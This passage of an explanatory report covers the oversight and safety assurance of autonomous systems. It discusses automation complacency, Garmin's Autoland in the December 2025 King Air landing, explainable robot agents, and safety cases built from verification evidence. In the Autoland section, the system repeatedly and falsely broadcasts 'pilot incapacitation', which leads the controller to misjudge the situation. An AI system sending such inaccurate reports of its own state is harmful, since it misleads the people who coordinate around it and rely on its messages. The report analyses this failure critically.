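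When a satellite is out of contact with the ground, operators cannot notice a ruptured fuel line until the next pass. Training them to decide faster would not help, because they must notice the fault before they can decide how to respond.

If a slow waste-sorting arm can put a canister down safely and wait, the operator may have hours to decide what it should do next. But the operator also has to understand what is on the table, often from a camera image and incomplete records. If the image does not show whether the metal has corroded, another camera angle or a radiation reading would help more than extra time.

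An automatic fallback is most valuable in aircraft, where operators have the least time to react. It can start a turn while the pilot is still working out what has happened.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are poor at watching automation that nearly always works, especially when they have something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this "automation-induced complacency" harms performance. Their participants performed flight tasks by hand while also watching for failures in an automated system that checked for malfunctions. They noticed fewer failures when the system's reliability was constant, whether high or low, than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

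The participants could evidently recognise the failures, but missed them because of how they divided their attention. Automating a machine saves little labour if an operator must still watch it and do nothing else. Employers will therefore want to give that operator more machines or other duties, and people miss failures under those conditions.

It can be reasonable to spend less time checking a source that is nearly always right, though the word "complacency" suggests laziness. But the rare failure may be catastrophic.

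Laboratory results do not give the error rate of a trained crew. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, studied 120 people who were not pilots and had received 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. Professionals know better what a fault looks like, but after years without a failure they may also trust the automation more. Experimenters also have to make failures fairly common to measure anything in a short session, whereas a supervisor at work may wait years for one.

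A person who only watches can also lose track of what the machine is doing. To take over an aircraft, a pilot needs to know its altitude, fuel, clearances and current manoeuvre. If the software hands over control because it cannot handle a situation, the pilot has to gather this information while dealing with that difficult situation.

Better automation makes the problem worse because operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose a system needs a person to take over once in 1,000 hours, and its operator works 1,500 hours a year. The operator takes over once or twice a year. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, this falls to about once in seven years. Simulator training can replace some of the missing practice, as it already does for airline pilots.

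The share of dangerous failures a supervisor catches in time also limits how much they can improve safety. Catching half of them halves the accident rate, and catching nine in ten reduces it tenfold. To bring a system with one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours down to aviation's limit of one in a billion, a supervisor would have to miss only one failure in 10,000, and no experiment suggests that people can watch a screen that well.

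Some emergencies also disable the human supervisor. In June 2023, a business jet flew past its destination on Long Island and crashed in Virginia. The NTSB (2025), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the people on board had probably become incapacitated by hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, after the cabin lost pressure. It could not determine why the pressure fell, or how quickly.

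Hypoxia impairs the judgement that a pilot needs to recognise it. The NTSB explains that a gradual loss of pressure can be at least as dangerous as a rapid one, since the pilot may be unable to respond effectively by the time the problem becomes apparent. An alarm therefore helps only if it sounds while someone can still understand it.

### When the machine takes over from the pilot

Garmin's Autoland is designed for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time. The pilot's inaction can therefore give the system control, whereas inaction would usually withhold it. Once started, Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

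Garmin introduced the system in 2019. The FAA approved it for the Piper M600, the Cirrus Vision Jet and the Daher TBM 940 in 2020, according to King Air Magazine. More than 1,700 aircraft in service were equipped with it, according to the magazine's account of the first emergency use.

That first use came on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

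Both pilots were conscious throughout and could have taken control. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on while they monitored it. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They were ready to fly manually if Autoland malfunctioned.

The operator also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function" as a reason for the decision. The pilots could only accept Autoland's whole plan or switch it off. A system that let them choose the airport while it continued to fly might have given them better control, but it would need more complicated software and could confuse a passenger in an emergency.

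Autoland repeatedly and falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation". It apparently inferred from the circumstances that activated it that nobody could fly. The mistake did not affect the landing, but it misled people outside the aircraft. Another pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure. The tower controller nevertheless described the King Air as having no radio. He cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. A more accurate message would have been "emergency landing system active, pilot condition unknown".

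The King Air landing shows that Autoland can work outside tests and demonstrations, but one success is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Certification tests provide far more evidence. Much of the account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer. The NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation when AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* appeared.

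### Asking an agent why

Explanations can help a supervisor understand what an agent is doing. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots that can answer questions about their decisions. A "Central Executive" contains a BDI agent, which makes the decisions, and an Explainer, which answers the questions. Other components may exchange data directly, but must send the Central Executive a copy so that the Explainer has the information it needs.

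One example is a rover that measures radiation in a store full of waste drums. It sets out from waypoint A for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. An operator asks, "Why did you go to C instead of B?" The Explainer searches the agent's trace for the sensor reading, the belief it produced and the plan the belief triggered. It answers that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover must not collide with obstacles.

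The second kind of question is about something the rover has not done. An inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to X?" The trace has no record of this, because the rover never tried. The Explainer therefore has the agent do a dry run, evaluating the instruction without moving. The agent finds that it cannot carry out the relevant plan, and the Explainer reports that the map places X closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

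A dry run lets an inspector test a safety rule without understanding temporal logic, but it covers only one instruction and the agent's current beliefs. If the map changes, the result may change. AJPF would still have to check whether the agent could ever choose to go too close to a drum. Engineers would also have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle to allow dry runs, and make sure that a hypothetical instruction could not reach the motors or add beliefs that remain after the dry run.

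Both kinds of answer draw on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. The agent might mistake a shadow for an obstacle, for example, so Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle.

The paper describes itself as a vision paper and leaves building the system to future work, so nobody has tested whether this design improves oversight. The user studies it cites are small. One asked 16 people with a stake in nuclear work what they would want to know in various scenarios. Two others, with 30 and 38 participants, found that people often preferred explanations that mention the goal of an action. The larger study's researchers acknowledged that those explanations may have done better because they were longer and more detailed.

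The study of 38 people also found that explanations can compensate for mildly undesirable behaviour. That may be welcome in a social robot, but it is a concern at a nuclear site. An explanation that makes an operator more forgiving does not make the robot safer, and may lead the operator to check it less. A better test would measure whether explanations help people catch more of the agent's errors and wrongly reject fewer of its good decisions.

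Explanations also take time to read. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend shorter ones in emergencies, so that operators have time to prevent an accident. An operator can ask several questions while a canister waits on a table, but a pilot with 19 seconds to avoid another aircraft needs to know where it is and which way to turn. The pilot can ask for the reasons after landing.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

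In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter complacency among its safety drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Critics of human oversight warn that supervisors can be blamed for systems over which they had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a supervisor in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The manufacturer can also describe its product as supervised, and so have less reason to fix the faults that supervisors are supposed to catch.

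Supporters can reply that people catch errors that software misses. People often have information the machine lacks, and they can recognise when a situation falls outside what its designers considered. A named person with the power to stop a machine also has a strong reason to pay attention. Removing that person because people sometimes fail would remove a useful protection. The Tempe driver might have prevented the death by watching the road.

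Both positions can be right about different systems. Yi observes in the World Economic Forum article that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. In the head-on encounter, a remote pilot with 19 seconds may be a real safeguard, but the same pilot would have almost no chance to act with a shorter-range sensor.

EASA warns in its 2026 conference paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In its earlier concept paper, however, EASA holds the person accountable throughout at Level 2, even at Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions fairly independently. EASA leaves open how responsibility should change at Level 3.

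Developers can test whether a supervisor is an effective safeguard much as they would test a sensor, by introducing faults into a realistic simulation, without warning and among the supervisor's normal duties, and counting how many the supervisor catches in time. If the supervisor catches all of about 60 faults, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the supervisor misses no more than one in 20 under the test conditions. Supervisors who know they are in a trial will probably be more alert than usual, so they may miss more faults in normal operation. If supervisors often miss faults in the test, designers should change the task or stop relying on human intervention, and should not hold individuals responsible for the misses.

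Responsibility then has to extend to the people who made the earlier decisions. Yi argues that it should cover the designer who set the system's objectives, the manufacturer, the operator, the regulator and the supervisor. This requires records of the information the system received, the alternatives it considered and every transfer of control. A BDI agent's trace supplies part of that record, but it does not show what appeared on the supervisor's screen, or when. An investigator could use the trace to establish why an aircraft turned left, but would need those missing details to establish whether anyone had a fair chance to stop it.

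## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A regulator assessing an unmanned aircraft may receive a proof about its agent, error rates for its sensors, flight-test results and a trial of its remote pilots. None of these covers the whole aircraft, so the developer has to explain how they fit together, usually in a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a drum". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts people can trust. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case also states the system, use and setting it covers (its context) and what the argument relies on without proving (its assumptions).

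Many developers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes in a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it gives the strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones, each in its own rectangle. Circles at the bottom name the evidence. Rounded boxes at the side hold the context, ovals marked "A" hold assumptions, and a small diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. If someone discredits a test, a reader can follow the lines up from its circle to see which claims relied on it.

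*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reports that developers commonly cite existing verification results as evidence, and proposes deriving the checks from the claims instead. Starting from the claim reduces the risk of proving something slightly different from what the argument needs. The developers of an inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* worked in a similar order: they analysed the hazards with AdvoCATE, a tool for building safety cases, then wrote 28 requirements and checked them with several verification tools.

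### An argument for keeping 500 feet apart

The developer of an unmanned aircraft could realistically claim that it comes within 500 feet of another aircraft no more often than the authority accepts. No evidence could show that it always keeps this distance, because any sensor will sometimes miss something. The context of the claim would specify the software version, the permitted weather and airspace, and the maximum speed of other traffic, say 160 knots.

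The strategy is to follow an encounter from detection to the turn, then consider what happens if a step fails. The steps must all finish before the aircraft meet. Two aircraft flying head-on at 160 knots each close at about 540 feet per second, and the turn in the earlier example takes about 16 seconds to move the aircraft 500 feet aside. If the steps before the turn take up to 12 seconds, the aircraft needs 28 seconds of warning, so the sensor must report the other aircraft when it is at least about 15,100 feet away (28 × 540). A sensor trial that counted detections at 12,000 feet as successes would not show that the sensor meets this requirement.

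An item of evidence discharges an assumption if it supports something that another part of the argument took for granted.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption it discharges | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports other aircraft by 15,100 feet, with a known miss rate | Trial flights past another aircraft | The agent's belief about intruders is usually true and timely | Whether the trials represent the weather and traffic in service |
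| The agent orders avoidance whenever it believes there is an intruder | AJPF check of a property that requires the command | The planner receives a request when it should | Whether the environment model lists every input |
| The planner's route keeps 500 feet clear | Proof about the algorithm and tests of the code | The agent can rely on the route | Intruders that turn or climb |
| The flight controls follow the route | Simulation and flight tests | The aircraft turns as the planner expects | Ice, damage and strong winds |
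| The steps before the turn take at most 12 seconds | Measurements on the flight computer | "Eventually" in the AJPF proof means soon enough | Whether the tests included the slowest case |
| A separate fallback acts if the others fail | Proof and deliberate fault tests | A single failure need not cause a loss of separation | Faults that affect both systems |

The evidence can be combined only if all its parts use the same definitions. Suppose the sensor trial counts every detection, but the abstraction engine ignores any that last less than a second. The trial and the AJPF proof could both be correct, yet the agent could receive no report of an aircraft that the sensor briefly detected.

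The 1,001 head-on encounters described earlier could support the claims about the planner and flight controls, but only for intruders that hold their course. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) proposes a way to find harder cases. One language model writes unusual scenarios, another criticises them, and a simulator runs the refined versions. The results can reveal faults and serve as traceable evidence for a safety case, but they cannot by themselves give a failure rate, because difficult scenarios are much more common in such tests than in service.

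For each open item, the developer can collect more evidence, add a protection or narrow the context. For example, forbidding flight in icing conditions removes one doubt about the turn but makes the aircraft less useful.

### A rover verified with several tools

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, matched different tools to different parts of a simulated Mars rover. A GWENDOLEN agent drives the rover between waypoints. It must skip any waypoint with high radiation and keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind. The team checked four parts of the system:

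- **The agent.** AJPF proved that whenever the agent orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there.
- **Its response to the surroundings.** In a separate model, Dafny proved that the rover takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready.
- **Messages.** A model checker for communicating programs checked that a request to move the arm eventually gets a result.
- **Assumptions about the environment.** Runtime monitors checked, for example, that readings of wind and radiation were never negative.

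The team does not report finding any faults with these checks. The study shows that one project can use the tools together, but not how much safer the combination makes a rover. Cardoso and colleagues also left the task of linking the results for future work. The AJPF result holds only if every move ends with the agent believing it has arrived. The message check shows only that a request gets a result, which could be a report of failure.

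One of the Dafny conditions requires the software to label a waypoint "Fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5, but a program that labelled every waypoint "Fine" would satisfy it. Safety depends on the converse, that any waypoint labelled "Fine" has low wind and radiation. The runtime monitor, as the team describes it, checks the condition in the same direction, so it would miss the same error.

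### Three methods applied to one handover

Engineers can also apply several methods to the same task and investigate any disagreement between the results. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, did this for a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set targets of 95 per cent successful handovers for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory.

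An initial model in PRISM gave a success rate of almost 100 per cent. A simulation that ran the robot's real control code succeeded in only 80 of 100 attempts, mainly because the robot sometimes dropped the object, a possibility the PRISM model did not include. In trials with ten volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot lost its grip twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and failed to locate the hand three times.

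The team adjusted the simulation to match these failures, and its success rate became 87.8 per cent over 500 runs. Putting the measured sensor errors into PRISM still gave almost 100 per cent, because the model let each sensor try again until the robot ran out of time. The team had measured failures per handover, so they changed the model to allow one reading per sensor. They then added the dropped objects and a software crash that had occurred in one simulated run. The result was

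    (1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The close agreement between the final figures is weak evidence that all three are right, because the team had fitted both models to the trials. If the attempts were independent, the trials are compatible with a true rate of roughly 80 to 94 per cent. The attempts may not have been independent, however, because two volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures.

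The disagreements were more informative because they exposed the missing grip failures and the mistaken assumption about repeated readings. The simulation also revealed the crash. If the crash happens once in 500 attempts, there is an 82 per cent chance that it would not occur in 100 real handovers.

Several methods can leave the same gap in the evidence, as happened with the safety requirement that the robot must not release the object if the person is not ready. In the trials the person was always ready, so the team could not measure how often the sensors wrongly indicate readiness. They set this rate to zero in PRISM, which then calculated that the requirement would hold with probability 1. The simulation passed all 53 relevant tests, but its check used the sensor readings to define "ready". None of the three methods therefore showed how often a sensor error would make the robot drop the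 object.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose choosing evidence according to the kind of decision. Their framework has three layers:

| Layer | Example in an unmanned aircraft | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | The autopilot holds a course | Tests in realistic flight scenarios, and proofs about the control system |
| Rules | The agent follows the Rules of the Air | Model checking of its decisions against the rules |
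| Principles | The agent handles a situation that the rules do not cover, or decides to break a rule | Model checking of explicit priorities, or scenarios that test its judgement |

The 500-foot requirement is a rule. Suppose an aircraft is nearly out of fuel and must pass 400 feet from another aircraft to reach the only runway. Deciding whether to break the rule belongs to the principles layer, and the safety case has to specify which exceptions are acceptable.

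Fisher and colleagues suggest that requirements for software that replaces a person should start with what that person must do to get a licence. A written examination reveals little about software that can memorise the answers, so assessors should instead test whether it applies the rules in realistic situations. Developers must also write down what examiners take for granted. For example, no rule tells pilots to check that the aircraft has both wings, but a human pilot would notice if one had come off.

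Evidence for the principles layer is the least developed. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. They cite an early attempt at proof for an unmanned aircraft that used a simple ethical ranking of outcomes when no rule covered its situation. A model checker can show that an agent follows such a ranking, but people still have to judge whether the ranking is right. Engineers also need evidence that the agent recognises when the ordinary rules no longer fit.

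### Doubts that would defeat the argument

A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would weaken or invalidate part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A possible defeater is "unless there is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes".

The team reviewed 46 papers and found that developers often record such doubts inconsistently. They propose a standard card that states what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers will respond. The card also records the remaining risk and whether the doubt is still open.

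One of their cards challenges the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The claim rests on the assumption that combining radio, radar and camera data makes detection more reliable. But if the sensors disagree, the software may switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", and poor calibration can make their errors reinforce each other. In the 500-foot argument, this would cast doubt on the sensor's miss rate and the 12-second limit, and also on the fallback if it used the same combined data.

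The card's proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This may reduce glare, but it does not address radar clutter or poor calibration, which are also listed on the card. Reviewers therefore still need to read a completed card critically. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the format on a drone and a molecular device but left user studies to future work, so there is not yet evidence that the cards help reviewers find more faults.

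### Confirmation bias and numerical confidence

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team that has to show its system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Defenders can reply that any approval process gives developers a reason to favour evidence that their system is safe. A safety case at least sets out their reasoning, so an independent reviewer can challenge it. Searching for defeaters also makes finding faults an explicit part of the team's work. But Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many minor doubts and leave out serious ones. Independent reviewers should therefore raise their own doubts as well as check the developer's list.

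Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument is also difficult. If experts are 95 per cent confident in each of the six smaller claims about the aircraft, and their doubts are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. It could be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent, depending on how the doubts are related. The 95 per cent figures are even harder to justify. Engineers can use a sensor trial to support a statistical estimate, but they have no comparable way to calculate the probability that they listed every input to the agent.

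Supporters can answer that rough numbers still help a team decide which doubt to investigate first, and that the lower bound of 70 per cent holds without assuming independence. A team can also explain its confidence in words. Webster and colleagues cite work that separates the safety argument from a confidence argument, which justifies relying on the evidence. This avoids false precision, but leaves the regulator to judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

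### Why industry seldom uses these methods

The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues finds that some useful techniques are well known in universities but have not become regular practice. The report is based on discussions in June 2024 among 30 participants, nearly all of them researchers, and is not a survey of companies.

Part of the problem is that researchers in formal methods often lack detailed industrial-scale case studies, while people who build agents and robots may not know what formal methods can do. Without shared benchmarks, companies also have little basis for comparing tools. Realistic test environments are expensive, and existing modelling languages cannot easily represent everything an autonomous system does.

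The participants could not say in general how to combine the outputs of different tools into one defensible argument, or how to be sure that two tools had checked the same property. A manufacturer could therefore pay for several kinds of expertise and still not know whether a regulator would accept the result. The participants also expected regulators to take a long time to catch up with the technology.

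Their roadmap calls for benchmark case studies and standard evidence templates within ten years. It places reusable safety-case patterns and tools that work together 10 to 20 years away, and broad regulatory acceptance more than 20 years away.
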